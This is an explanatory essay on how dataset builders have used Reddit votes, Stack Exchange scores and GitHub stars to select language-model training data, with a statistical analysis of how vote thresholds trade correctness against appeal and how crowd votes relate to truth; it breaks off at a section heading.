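# Upvotes, stars and engagement as measures of quality in AI training data

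## Which votes, likes and stars have been used to choose training data?

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next word in existing text, so what it can write depends heavily on which text its developers choose. The open web contains a great deal of spam, boilerplate and nonsense, and nobody can read billions of pages to pick out the good ones. One of the simplest shortcuts developers have used is to select by popularity. They might keep pages that users of the discussion site Reddit voted up, answers that programmers endorsed on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, or code that many people starred on GitHub, a site for hosting and sharing source code. People have already given these reactions, and the records are easy to collect.

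A count of audience reactions, such as votes, stars, likes, shares or views, is a popularity signal. Developers often use it as a proxy for correctness. A claim is correct if it is true, and code is correct if it does what it should, whatever the audience thinks. But popularity also reflects appeal, which is anything else that makes an audience approve of a post, such as humor, good timing or agreement with what people already thought. Filtering by the count alone cannot separate correctness from appeal. Whether a model trained on popular text learns to be correct or to please therefore depends on what the voters rewarded, which differs from site to site.

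### Why builders want good demonstrations

A demonstration is a piece of human text, code or behaviour that a model learns to imitate. In ordinary machine learning, engineers collect examples of a task done correctly and train a system to reproduce them. In 2019 Radford, Wu and colleagues proposed a cheaper approach in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2. They suspected that ordinary web text is full of unintended demonstrations, and that a large enough model would learn the tasks while learning to predict the text. One of their examples is a passage quoting a man who dislikes the English word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". A model that has to predict many such passages learns something about translating French. On this view every page in the training set demonstrates something, if only how people write on the web, so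 choosing the pages also means choosing whom the model will copy.

The choice of demonstrations matters more when there are few of them. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) took a model that had finished pretraining, the first and by far the largest round of training, and trained it further on just 1,000 prompts with responses. They proposed that a model gets almost all its knowledge from pretraining, and that the later round mainly teaches it the format for answering users. If they are right, a thousand examples do much to determine how a system talks to people, so the rule for picking them deserves some scrutiny.

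The choice of training data also matters for safety. An AI system that searches freely for whatever earns the best result may choose a course of action that no sensible person would have considered. One proposed remedy is to train the system only to imitate what careful people would do in its place. Such an imitator should share the limits of the people in its training data and, with luck, their scruples, so its safety depends on who those people are. A builder who has no direct way to identify careful people, and uses the most-upvoted people instead, is assuming that audiences reward care.

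### How a score arises on each site

Reddit is a collection of forums, called subreddits, in which users post links or text and comment on one another's posts. Any user can vote a post or comment up or down, and each vote shifts its score slightly (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020, *TuringAdvice*). The score, which Reddit calls karma, is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes. Each user also has a karma total for everything they have posted, but it reflects their upvotes only approximately, according to Reddit help pages quoted by Android Authority. Dataset builders use the scores of individual posts and comments, which reflect votes more directly.

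Reddit also uses the score to decide what people see. According to the guide *What Is Reddit?*, comments with the highest scores appear at the top by default, while Reddit ranks posts by both score and age, so a post with a score of 8 from half an hour ago appears above one with the same score from an hour ago. Readers can instead sort by "controversial" to find posts with many votes in both directions. A comment with 4 upvotes and 1 downvote has the same score as one with 503 upvotes and 500 downvotes, so both would pass a filter that requires a score of at least 3.

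The Reddit help passage that Android Authority quotes advises users who want karma to write posts and comments that communities find valuable. This is a broad standard for votes, which a joke can meet as well as a correct answer can, and in some subreddits more easily.

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, each devoted to one subject. The most popular is Stack Overflow, which is for programmers. The network's operators have come closest to telling people to vote for correctness. Stack Overflow's *Vote Early, Vote Often* (2010) says the purpose of voting is to lift good content to the top and send incorrect content to the bottom. Users whose posts do well also earn reputation points, which give them privileges such as editing and moderating. Stack Overflow has compared this system to a representative democracy in which voting is the main way the community governs itself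 from day to day.

According to Stack Overflow (2025), users historically needed 15 reputation points to upvote and 125 to downvote. Users between those thresholds could upvote answers but not downvote them, which presumably raised scores. In November 2025 the company announced that it had opened voting to all users through a new kind of "free vote". The Stack Exchange scores in the datasets described below all predate that change, so they come from voters who had already earned some approval on the site. The 2025 announcement also describes votes as a sign of what the community values, a softer standard than the one of 2010. Two blog posts hardly prove a change of policy, but the two standards are easy to confuse.

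GitHub users can star a repository, which is a project's code together with its history, but they can't downvote one. GitHub's help page, *Saving repositories with stars*, describes starring as a way to find a project again and to show appreciation to its maintainer, neither of which requires having run the code. GitHub also uses star counts in many of its rankings and in its page of popular projects. *What's in a GitHub Star?* (Borges and Tulio Valente, 2018) likewise found that developers star repositories mainly to show appreciation or to bookmark them. Three out of four developers check the star count before they use a project or contribute to it, but they also look at the quality of the code and documentation. A dataset filter usually uses the star count without these other checks. It also applies one count to a whole repository, although the model trains on individual files, including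 some that few of the people who starred the project will have opened.

### Pages that Reddit users linked to

To train GPT-2, Radford and colleagues wanted as large and varied a collection of text as possible. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, was big enough, but much of its text was nearly unintelligible, and filtering it by hand would have been too expensive. They relied on Reddit users' votes instead, collecting every outbound link that had received at least 3 karma and extracting the text from the linked pages. The resulting dataset, WebText, drew on 45 million links and is the best-known case of a vote threshold, a rule that keeps only items with at least a fixed score. The version used for GPT-2 excludes links from after December 2017 and all Wikipedia pages. After the team removed duplicates and did some further cleaning, it contained slightly over 8 million documents,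 or 40 gigabytes of text. The drop from 45 million links to 8 million documents happened after the threshold was applied, so it doesn't show how strict the threshold was.

The people who cast these votes were judging a link in a Reddit feed, where they saw a title, the name of a subreddit and perhaps some comments. Some will have opened the page, but Reddit lets people vote without doing so. Nobody had asked them whether the page was accurate or well written, and its author had not written it as an example to copy. Each vote also applied to the whole page. A few Reddit users liked something about the page that quoted the man who preferred "parfum", probably not his use of French, and his remark entered GPT-2's training data with the rest of the page.

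Radford and colleagues described a link's Reddit score only as a heuristic indicator of whether other users had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny". A score of 3 doesn't distinguish an educational page from a funny one, which has less reason to be accurate.

OpenAI published neither WebText nor the code that produced it, and others rebuilt it. According to the documentation of OpenWebText2, a later successor, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen made the first reconstruction, OpenWebTextCorpus. They removed near-duplicates and documents of fewer than 128 tokens (words or fragments of words), which left 8,013,769 documents, very close to the original's size. OpenWebText2's builders saw the use of Reddit as WebText's key innovation, because manual curation is expensive and Reddit's users were already doing it.

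*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenWebText2 was made. It is one of 22 datasets in the Pile, a training collection assembled by the research group EleutherAI. The team extracted the URLs from all Reddit submissions up to April 2020 and added together the scores of submissions that linked to the same URL. They then dropped every URL with a total below 3, fetched the remaining pages and removed near-duplicates. Adding the scores makes the rule looser than WebText's, because a page that three people posted, with a score of 1 each time, is included even though none of the three posts would have qualified for WebText.

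The raw collection, from which the team had removed only repeated addresses, held 69,547,149 documents, and the filtered one held 17,103,059. Both the vote threshold and the removal of near-duplicates contributed to the reduction, and the totals alone don't show how much each contributed. Gao and colleagues report a duplicate rate of 28 percent for OpenWebText2. If that rate applies to the pages that had already passed the threshold, then about 24 million pages passed and some 46 million, two thirds of the raw collection, had too few votes. On that reading, a score of 3 is a stricter threshold than it sounds, mostly because so many Reddit links get hardly any votes. The remaining documents were also longer on average, since they made up a quarter of the raw collection's documents but about a third of its text.

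### Comments and answers that the voters read

When developers train on Reddit comments or Stack Exchange answers, people have voted on the same text that the model will imitate, so it no longer matters whether voters clicked through to a page. Zellers and colleagues built a dataset of this kind to train models to give advice. It contains 616,000 pieces of advice on 188,000 situations, from subreddits on subjects such as relationships, legal trouble and technical support. They relaxed their selection criteria for this training set to get more data. For testing they were stricter, and used the top-scoring advice on each situation as the human standard to beat, reasoning that the crowd had judged it the most helpful. They acknowledged that other factors influence what gets upvoted.

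Their test also gives a small check on the votes. Paid judges compared pieces of advice on 200 situations without knowing where each had come from. They preferred the runner-up by Reddit score to the top-scoring advice 41 percent of the time, so they agreed with the voters by a modest margin. Both groups were rating how helpful the advice seemed, and nobody followed up on whether it worked.

Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens for training the OLMo language models, includes some 80 billion tokens of Reddit text, drawn from 378 million posts between December 2005 and March 2023. Its builders removed comments with a score (upvotes minus downvotes) below 3. They explained that low scores are more common among comments deep in long threads and among content that tends to provoke emotionally charged exchanges, and they cited WebText and OpenWebText as precedents. They also removed comments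 shorter than 500 characters, submissions shorter than 400, anything taken down by a moderator or its author, and anything from a list of more than 26,000 banned or sexually explicit subreddits.

Neither reason concerns whether a comment is true. A comment deep in a thread may have a low score only because few people scrolled that far, and careful corrections are often deep in threads because they have to come after the mistakes they correct. The builders also made each comment a separate document, because in trials with small models this gave better results on their tests than keeping threads together. As a result, the model sees each comment without the context in which voters approved of it.

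Zhou and colleagues put less trust in Reddit's scores because they observed that highly upvoted answers there tend to be humorous or trolling, and that sarcastic comments quite often get more votes than informative ones. They therefore used the score only to make a shortlist when choosing LIMA's thousand examples. They picked 150 prompts and responses by hand from the most upvoted posts in r/WritingPrompts, where users write stories from prompts. They also took 70 questions from r/AskReddit, a general question forum, to test the model, but left out the answers because the top ones were not necessarily reliable.

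"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" selected its Stack Exchange examples automatically, on the view that active members and moderators had kept the sites' standards high. It divided the sites into 75 on science, technology and mathematics and 99 on everything else, and drew 200 examples from each group. Within each site, it took the highest-scoring questions whose titles made sense alone, and kept the top answer to each if it scored at least 10. It then discarded answers under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters, answers in the first person and answers that referred to other answers, so that the responses would sound like an AI assistant. Because the question also had to score highly, a correct answer to an obscure question had little chance of being included.

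Gao and colleagues used a lower threshold for the Stack Exchange portion of the Pile. For each question they kept the top three answers, dropping any with fewer than three upvotes. This produced 15.6 million documents from 365 sites, most of them from Stack Overflow. They left out all metadata, so the training text includes the questions and selected answers but not the vote counts. The votes can therefore influence a model only by determining which answers are included, and an answer with three upvotes is presented the same way as one with thousands.

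The most lenient use of scores was in the training data for LLaMA, the model family that Meta released in early 2023. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, took the 28 largest Stack Exchange sites, which made up 2 percent of the training mixture, and sorted the answers by score from highest to lowest, with no stated minimum. Sorting removes no answers, but it probably still affects the model. If the answers to a question form a single document, as the description suggests, the most-upvoted answer directly follows the question and becomes the model's usual example of how to respond. For ordinary web pages, the team trained a simple model to recognise the kind of pages that Wikipedia cites as references, and discarded the rest. A Wikipedia citation is also a judgement of a page, though fewer people cite pages on Wikipedia than vote on Reddit, and they do it for a narrower purpose.

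### Repositories that collected stars

For the Pile's GitHub data, Gao and colleagues explicitly followed WebText's approach and used stars as a proxy for quality. They gathered only repositories with more than 100 stars and, for practical reasons, under a gigabyte in size. They extracted the text files, leaving out any above 100 kilobytes because most of the larger files were repetitive machine-generated code or data. That gave 630 gibibytes, of which they kept a random 95 to limit the Pile's overall size. Apart from the size limits, the star count was the only quality filter, and they left further filtering to future work.

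ControlFlag, a system that searches code for typing errors, collects common programming patterns from GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. It counts how often each pattern occurs, then flags patterns in new code that look like rare deviations from the common ones (Hasabnis, 2022, *Are Machine Programming Systems using Right Source-Code Measures to Select Code Repositories?*). If popular projects share a bad habit, the system will treat the habit as normal and may flag the better practice. Hasabnis objected that software engineers usually treat stars as a measure of popularity, and that established standards of software quality are based on properties such as accuracy and functionality, which stars do not measure.

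Dolma's builders also filtered code by stars, but more mildly, adopting a rule from an earlier code model, StarCoder, that excludes repositories with few or no stars. Touvron and colleagues describe no star rule for LLaMA's code. They filtered GitHub by licence and by surface features of the files, such as line length and the proportion of letters and digits.

Votes and stars helped select about 41 percent of the Pile by weight. Reddit votes, GitHub stars and Stack Exchange votes directly selected nearly 23 percent, made up of OpenWebText2 (10 percent), GitHub (7.6 percent) and Stack Exchange (5.1 percent). A further 18 percent comes from Common Crawl, which Gao and colleagues filtered with a quality classifier trained to tell good example documents from ordinary web pages. The good examples came from OpenWebText2, so Reddit votes indirectly influenced the selection of web pages that no Reddit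 user had ever linked to.

Likes and view counts play no comparable role in these recipes. The Pile includes subtitles from 173,651 YouTube videos, but Gao and colleagues found the videos through search terms and mention no minimum number of views or likes. The rules below date from 2019 to 2024, and the dataset builders often gave little or no reason for them.

| Dataset or system | Signal | Cut-off | Stated reason |
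|---|---|---|---|
| WebText, by Radford and colleagues | Karma of Reddit posts that link to a page | At least 3 | Cheap substitute for filtering by hand; other users found the link interesting, educational or funny |
| OpenWebText2, in the Pile, by Gao and colleagues | Reddit scores, added up for each address | Total of at least 3 | Net upvotes as a proxy for the quality of the linked page |
| Dolma, Reddit comments | Score of the comment | At least 3 | Low scores go with deeply nested comments and emotionally charged content; precedent of WebText |
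| Pile, Stack Exchange, by Gao and colleagues | Upvotes on the answer | Top three answers, each with at least 3 | None for the cut-off |
| LLaMA, Stack Exchange, by Touvron and colleagues | Score of the answer | None; sorted from highest to lowest | None for the sorting |
| LIMA, Stack Exchange, by Zhou and colleagues | Scores of question and answer | Top answer, score at least 10 | Members and moderators keep the quality high |
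| LIMA, r/WritingPrompts, by Zhou and colleagues | Reddit score as a shortlist | None; final choice by hand | Highly upvoted Reddit answers tend to be humorous or trolling |
| Pile, GitHub, by Gao and colleagues | Stars on the repository | More than 100 | Stars as a proxy for quality, after WebText |
| ControlFlag, as Hasabnis describes it | Stars on the repository | At least 100 | Starred repositories count as good quality |
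| Dolma, GitHub | Stars on the repository | Excludes repositories with few or none | To select high-quality code |

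## What does selecting on votes select for?

Anything that raises a post's votes, whether correctness, humor or luck, will be more common among posts that pass a vote threshold than among posts in general. The size of the difference depends on how strongly that factor raises votes and how strict the threshold is. Both effects are easy to calculate with a small model.

Give every post two numbers, C for its correctness and A for its appeal. The average post has 0 on both, and the unit is one standard deviation, so about two thirds of posts lie between −1 and +1, and a post with C = 2 is more correct than roughly 98 percent of the others. The post's score, rescaled to the same average and spread, is

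S = 0.3C + 0.6A + noise

The noise covers everything else that affects votes, such as the hour of posting. With these weights, voters reward correctness, but they reward appeal twice as much. The weights are made up for illustration, so they don't show how closely real votes follow the truth.

### The average post that passes

Assume for now that C and A are unrelated, so correct posts are on average as appealing as wrong ones, and that all the variables are normally distributed. The variance of S (its standard deviation squared) must be 1. Correctness contributes 0.3² = 0.09 and appeal contributes 0.6² = 0.36, which leaves 0.55 for the noise.

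Since C and A are unrelated, the correlation between S and C is simply the weight, 0.3, and the correlation between S and A is 0.6. A post with score s therefore has an average correctness of 0.3s and an average appeal of 0.6s. The same holds for the whole group of posts that pass a threshold:

average C of the kept posts = 0.3 × i

average A of the kept posts = 0.6 × i

where i is the average score of the kept posts. Plant and animal breeders need the same number when they decide which individuals to breed from, and they call it the selection intensity. Mackay (2020), in *Selection intensity*, a manual for plant breeders, gives the formula: the height of the bell curve at the cut-off, divided by the fraction kept. For the top 1 percent, the cut-off is at a score of 2.33, the curve has a height of 0.02665 there, and i is 2.665. The table in Groen Kennisnet's *Appendix*, part of a Dutch agricultural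 wiki, lists 1.271 for the top 25 percent and 3.367 for the top 0.1 percent.

Multiplying by the weights gives the top quarter of posts an average correctness of +0.38 and an average appeal of +0.76. The averages are +0.80 and +1.60 for the top 1 percent, and +1.01 and +2.02 for the top 0.1 percent. Selecting by votes raises both, but it raises appeal twice as much, however strict the cutoff.

A claim is often simply right or wrong. If posts with C above 0 count as correct, then half of all posts are correct, compared with about 65 percent of the top quarter and about 80 percent of the top 1 percent. Selecting on votes therefore does give a builder better data. However, more than half of the top 1 percent's average score comes from noise. The average is 2.67, with 1.47 from noise, 0.96 from appeal and 0.24 from correctness.

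Stricter selection also has diminishing returns. Going from the top 1 percent of posts to the top 0.1 percent discards nine in ten of the remaining posts and raises correctness by another 0.21. Mackay similarly warns breeders that selecting one candidate in a million instead of two raises the selection intensity by only 3 percent, and that the money might be better spent elsewhere.

The formula also works for datasets that keep the highest-voted answers to each question instead of applying one cut-off to everything. Mackay gives the expected values of the top three out of ten as 1.54, 1.00 and 0.66. Keeping only the top answer of ten would thus give an average correctness of +0.46 and an average appeal of +0.92. Keeping the top three, as in the Pile's Stack Exchange data, would give +0.32 and +0.64 if the question had ten answers.

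### When the true answer is the unwelcome one

Correctness and appeal are not always unrelated. Somebody asks a forum of enthusiasts whether a fashionable supplement works, and the true answer is no. On such questions the correct posts tend to be the disappointing ones. Suppose the correlation between C and A is −0.6, with the same weights as before. (The noise then needs a variance of 0.766 to keep the variance of S at 1.)

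The correlation between score and correctness now has two parts. Voters still reward correctness directly, which contributes 0.3. But more correct posts are, on average, less appealing, which subtracts 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The total is −0.06, so higher scores go with slightly lower correctness. The correlation between score and appeal, calculated the same way, is 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.42.

| Posts kept | C, if C and A are unrelated | A, if C and A are unrelated | C, at correlation −0.6 | A, at correlation −0.6 |
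|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 25% | +0.38 | +0.76 | −0.08 | +0.53 |
| Top 1% | +0.80 | +1.60 | −0.16 | +1.12 |
| Top 0.1% | +1.01 | +2.02 | −0.20 | +1.41 |

The top 1 percent of posts are now slightly less correct than posts picked at random, but much more appealing. About 44 percent of them are correct, compared with half of all posts. This loss is small, and the disappearance of the 0.80 gain matters more. With a correlation of −0.9, the loss would be serious, because the top 1 percent would have an average correctness of −0.64.

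If r is the correlation between correctness and appeal, the correlation between score and correctness is 0.3 + 0.6r, which is negative when r is below −0.3/0.6, or −0.5. Noise shrinks the effect of selection and a stricter threshold enlarges it, but only the weights and r affect its direction. If voters cared at least as much about correctness as about appeal, selecting by votes could lower correctness only if r were below −1, which is impossible.

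Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derived a more general version of this result, in which a measure is the sum of a goal and an error, both normal and possibly related. As the threshold rises, the average goal among the selected items grows in proportion to (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the goal, b is that of the error, and c is their covariance, a measure of how far they move together. They concluded that pushing the measure up also pushes the goal up, but they assumed that the goal varies more than the error, which means a + c cannot be negative. In the vote model the goal's part of the score is 0.3C, so a is only 0.09, while c is −0.108 when the correlation is −0.6. The sum is then negative, and their conclusion fails. The disagreement depends on whether correctness or everything else accounts for more of the variation in votes.

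### Correctness against appeal among the posts that pass

Even when correctness (C) and appeal (A) are unrelated across all posts, they are negatively related among the posts that pass the threshold, because a post that is strong on one needs less of the other to pass. To reach the top 1 percent, a post needs a score of 2.33. A very appealing post, with A = 3, gets 1.8 from its appeal and needs only 0.53 from correctness and luck together. A post of average appeal, with A = 0, needs the full 2.33 from them. As a result, among the posts that pass, average correctness is +0.47 for those with A = 3 and +1.20 for those with A = 0.

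Correctness and appeal are uncorrelated among all posts, but their correlation is −0.17 in the top quarter by votes and −0.21 in the top 1 percent. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it among hospital patients. Someone who reads only the most upvoted posts could conclude that more appealing posts tend to be less correct, which is true of those posts but not of posts in general. Training data selected by votes will contain the same negative correlation, whether or not a model trained on it learns the pattern.

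The score also becomes less informative as selection gets stricter. Its correlation with correctness is 0.3 among all posts, 0.15 in the top quarter and 0.10 in the top 1 percent, so a researcher who looked only at highly voted posts would find almost no relation between votes and correctness. The essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* describes the same pattern in arm and grip strength, which are strongly correlated even though the person with the strongest arm doesn't have the strongest grip. Likewise, the highest-scoring answer on a site will rarely be the most correct one, even where votes are a decent guide overall.

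### A low threshold and "only the most upvoted"

The model so far covers only posts that people have read and that are at least attempts at saying something. Raw web data also contains spam and text that makes no sense. Suppose that 40 of every 100 pages are junk with a correctness of −2, and that the other 60 average 0, so that the whole collection averages −0.8. A low threshold that removed all the junk and nothing else would raise the average by 0.8, the same gain that comes from keeping only the top 1 percent of readable posts. It would also leave the balance between correctness and appeal among the readable pages unchanged. These figures are invented too, but they make it plausible that most of the benefit of a vote threshold comes from removing the worst pages, which almost any audience can recognize as bad.

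A low threshold also removes the many posts that hardly anyone saw. If being overlooked is unrelated to quality, removing them shrinks the dataset without changing its average correctness.

Once the junk is gone, keeping only the most upvoted posts selects among readable posts by how much the audience liked them, so the result depends on the weights of C and A and the correlation between them. Zhou and colleagues found jokes and trolling among Reddit's top answers, as one would expect if appeal has the larger weight there, though other explanations would also fit.

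Strong selection on a measure can pick a poor candidate even when the measure correlates well with quality overall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift toward whatever they have already seen. The measure underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate systems, it had a 0.8 correlation with the user's actual satisfaction, yet the candidate that scored highest on it gave a satisfaction of 986, while the best candidate gave 56,539. They offered this as a suggestive example, not as evidence about real recommenders.

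### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. Most people know the idea in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, described four ways this can happen. They modelled selection as a rule that admits only items whose measure reaches a threshold, which is how a vote threshold works.

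The mildest kind is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. The 1.47 of noise in the average score of the top 1 percent is a pure case of this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, and suggests that this kind is the easiest to deal with because Bayes' rule can correct for it. In the vote model, the correction is to multiply a score by 0.3 to get the expected correctness. This stops a builder from expecting too much of a high score, but it leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same posts pass.

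Appeal is closer to what Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause, a factor other than the goal that affects the measure and that the person selecting has not accounted for. A cause that behaves like random noise only makes the regressional effect worse, but appeal can do more damage when it is negatively related to correctness.

Extremal Goodhart happens when a measure relates to its goal differently at extreme values. Reddit shows high-scoring posts to more people, so a post that does well in a specialist forum may reach readers who know nothing about the subject. If the specialists vote mainly on correctness and the newcomers mainly on appeal, a score of 5,000 is a different kind of evidence from a score of 50, and checking posts with modest scores would not reveal the difference. According to *Embedded Agency*, extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional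 Goodhart because the change can be sharp and come with little warning.

The other two forms of Goodhart's law, causal and adversarial, require somebody to act on the measure or on what produces it. In causal Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything. A builder intervenes in this sense by training a model to earn votes, but not by only filtering old posts. Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims, such as a code repository owner who buys stars. A builder who later filters the data inherits their distortions of the count, even if none of them had AI training in mind.

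### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is exposure, or how many people see an answer. A careful answer that ten people saw will usually get fewer votes than a mediocre one that ten thousand saw. If exposure is a matter of luck, it adds noise and weakens both weights equally. For example, weights of 0.3 and 0.6 might become 0.15 and 0.3. All the gains in the table would then halve, but the point at which selection starts to lower correctness would stay at −0.5. If exposure depends on a catchy title, it adds to the weight of appeal and moves that point closer to zero.

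The model also has a single audience, while real datasets combine many. If voters on a technical site reversed the weights, to 0.6 for correctness and 0.3 for appeal, their top 1 percent would have an average correctness of +1.60, and still +1.12 at a correlation of −0.6. A single cut-off for a whole platform mixes such communities with ones that vote for jokes, and favours the communities with the most voters.

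The effect of selection also depends on the shape of the distributions. Most posts get a handful of votes and a few get thousands. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied a goal between 0 and 1 and an unrelated error that follows a power law, a standard heavy-tailed distribution. As the threshold rose, the average goal among the selected items first increased and then fell sharply, back to where it would have been without any selection. With power-law errors, an item whose measure is enormous almost certainly got there by error, whatever its quality. Their rule of thumb for such errors is to keep at least about half of the items, even when measure and goal have a correlation of 0.9. Keeping only the top 1 percent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. *Take Goodhart Seriously*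 (2025) also finds that as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's, further selection goes from useful to useless and then to harmful.

Uneven scores alone are not enough to conclude that strict vote thresholds fail in this way. Keeping the top 1 percent depends only on the order of the posts, and taking the logarithm of every score leaves that order unchanged. If popularity multiplies votes, so that an appealing post gets three times as many rather than three more, the logarithms may well follow a bell curve, and the simple model applies to them unchanged. The tails matter only if the error is heavier-tailed than correctness on a scale where the two add up to the score.

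There is little evidence on whether errors in measures of quality have heavy tails. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied reward models, which are trained to predict human approval, and found errors consistent with light tails. They also cautioned that heavy tails are common in many real-world settings. Heavy tails are more likely in votes on a site that shows popular posts to more people, because each vote helps attract others. El-Mhamdi and Hoang name such feedback loops as a possible source of heavy tails.

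Their worst case drops the assumption that the error is unrelated to the goal. They constructed an example in which the error averages zero and has the same variance for good and bad items, but has the heaviest tails for the worst items. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the selected items falls without limit. For votes, this would mean that false posts get no more votes than they deserve on average, but are more likely than true ones to go viral. Selecting only the most upvoted posts would then yield mostly false ones, even though a low threshold would let in few.

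## When does a crowd's vote follow the truth?

The vote model doesn't specify how much real voters care about correctness. One argument for trusting them is a theorem from 1785, which implies that, under strict assumptions, a large enough crowd is almost always right even if each member does only slightly better than a coin toss. Voting on a website breaks most of those assumptions.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

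The theorem comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. It concerns a group that decides by majority vote between two possible answers, one of them correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Condorcet assumed that the voters are competent and independent. Competence means that each voter has the same chance p of being right, with p above one half. Independence means that knowing whether one voter is right gives no information about the others. Under these assumptions, the chance of a correct majority rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

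Suppose 101 voters are each independently right 55 percent of the time. On average 55.55 of them vote correctly, with a standard deviation of 5. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer vote correctly, which is about one standard deviation below the average and happens about 16 percent of the time, so the group is right about 84 percent of the time. With 1,001 such voters, the group is right 99.9 percent of the time. Even if each voter were right only 51 percent of the time, a group of 9,999 would reach a correct majority 98 percent of the time.

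If p is below one half, the effect reverses. When the 101 voters are each right 45 percent of the time, the majority is right only about 16 percent of the time, and with 1,001 voters it is right less than 0.1 percent of the time. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that we should not assume p is above one half, because for an arbitrary sequence of voters the theorem's conclusion almost surely fails unless more rational voters get more weight.

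Someone who knows nothing about a question and guesses between two answers will be right about half the time. Voters, even intelligent ones, do worse only when something leads them to prefer the wrong answer, such as a widespread misconception or a wrong answer that sounds better than the right one.

### How shared errors shrink the crowd

A secret ballot is not enough to make voters independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voters who never influence one another still share evidence, concepts and methods, and these common causes usually make them right or wrong together. On a website, one common cause is the post itself, so a confident, well-written wrong answer can mislead many voters at once.

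Suppose the correlation between any two voters' correctness is 0.1. A voter who is right 55 percent of the time overall is then right 59.5 percent of the time when a given other voter is right, and 49.5 percent of the time when that voter is wrong. This is a weak dependence, which hardly anyone would notice between two people. But survey statisticians have a formula, named after Leslie Kish, for how many independent votes N correlated ones are worth:

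N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. For 101 votes and a correlation of 0.1, this gives 101/11, or about 9. Nine independent voters at 55 percent reach a correct majority 62 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for 101. Adding voters hardly helps, because 1,001 votes are worth 9.9 and no number of votes is worth more than 10.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives the error rate of an unlimited crowd with such shared influences as Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ). Here p is the chance that each voter is right, and Φ converts a position on the bell curve into the share of cases below it. The correlation between the voters' underlying leanings is ρ, which is a little higher than the correlation between their votes. For p = 0.55 and ρ = 0.1, even an unlimited crowd is wrong about 35 percent of the time.

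Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) used Kish's formula to study teams of AI agents in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. In one experiment, up to 30 copies of a language model answered 1,017 mathematical word problems and then revised their answers. When the copies saw one another's answers before revising, the team's effective number of different answers levelled off at about 1.8. When each copy saw only its own earlier answer, the number was about 6. Even then, the copies tended to be right or wrong on the same problems, so extra copies soon stopped adding information about which answer was correct. Human voters have more varied backgrounds than copies of one model, so these figures don't transfer to Reddit, but they show that seeing others' answers may add little to a group that already shares its errors.

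Shared errors can also be concentrated in certain questions. Suppose voters are right 60 percent of the time on five questions out of six, and 30 percent of the time on the sixth, where a common misconception misleads them. Overall they are still right 55 percent of the time. A majority vote among 101 of them gets about 98 percent of the ordinary questions right. It gets almost none of the deceptive ones right, while a single voter picked at random would get 30 percent. The crowd's total is 82 percent, and adding voters cannot raise it above about 83 percent.

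The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between Condorcet's two assumptions. Voters are independent only if one holds fixed everything that influences them all, but some of those fixed circumstances will be misleading, and in them most voters are wrong. The entry therefore rejects the claim that huge crowds are infallible, but keeps the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable. The errors that remain are popular misconceptions, which are awkward for somebody selecting training data because the crowd would endorse them almost every time.

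### How a site's score differs from a jury's verdict

Jurors all hear the same case and all vote on a question that has a right answer, whereas a Reddit score comes from whoever happened to see a post and cared enough to click. People who care enough to vote have often already taken a side. *Trust the crowd*, a 2026 paper on fact-checking by ordinary users, mentions earlier findings that these users more often check claims made by people with opposing views.

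Posts also get very different numbers of viewers. In *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, Stoddard (2015) studied Hacker News, where users submit and vote on links about programming and technology. He looked at stories that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes within 30 minutes of submission. Whether such a story started on the first page or a later one depended mostly on what else was in the ranking at that moment. Stories that started on the first page ended with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

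A majority verdict depends on the share of votes, but a Reddit score is upvotes minus downvotes, so a post that 60 percent of 1,000 voters approve of scores higher than one that 95 percent of 100 voters approve of. Reddit also displays the current score, which can influence later voters and make their votes less independent.

Finally, nobody asks voters whether a post is true. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. Many upvoted posts, such as jokes and stories, have no correct version to vote for, and even when there is one, people may be voting on appeal. Condorcet's reasoning then applies to what readers like instead of what is true, so a large crowd may be very reliable at finding the answer that most readers like.

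These differences suggest that votes are most likely to follow the truth when voters can check the claim, judge it independently, know the field and lose something by being wrong. Checking and knowledge both help keep each voter's chance of being right above one half, and one can partly replace the other. Independent judgement makes additional votes useful. A voter who loses by being wrong has a reason to put correctness before appeal. Several studies have compared popularity with an outside standard, and each is relevant to one or two of these conditions.

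### How much of a score is exposure

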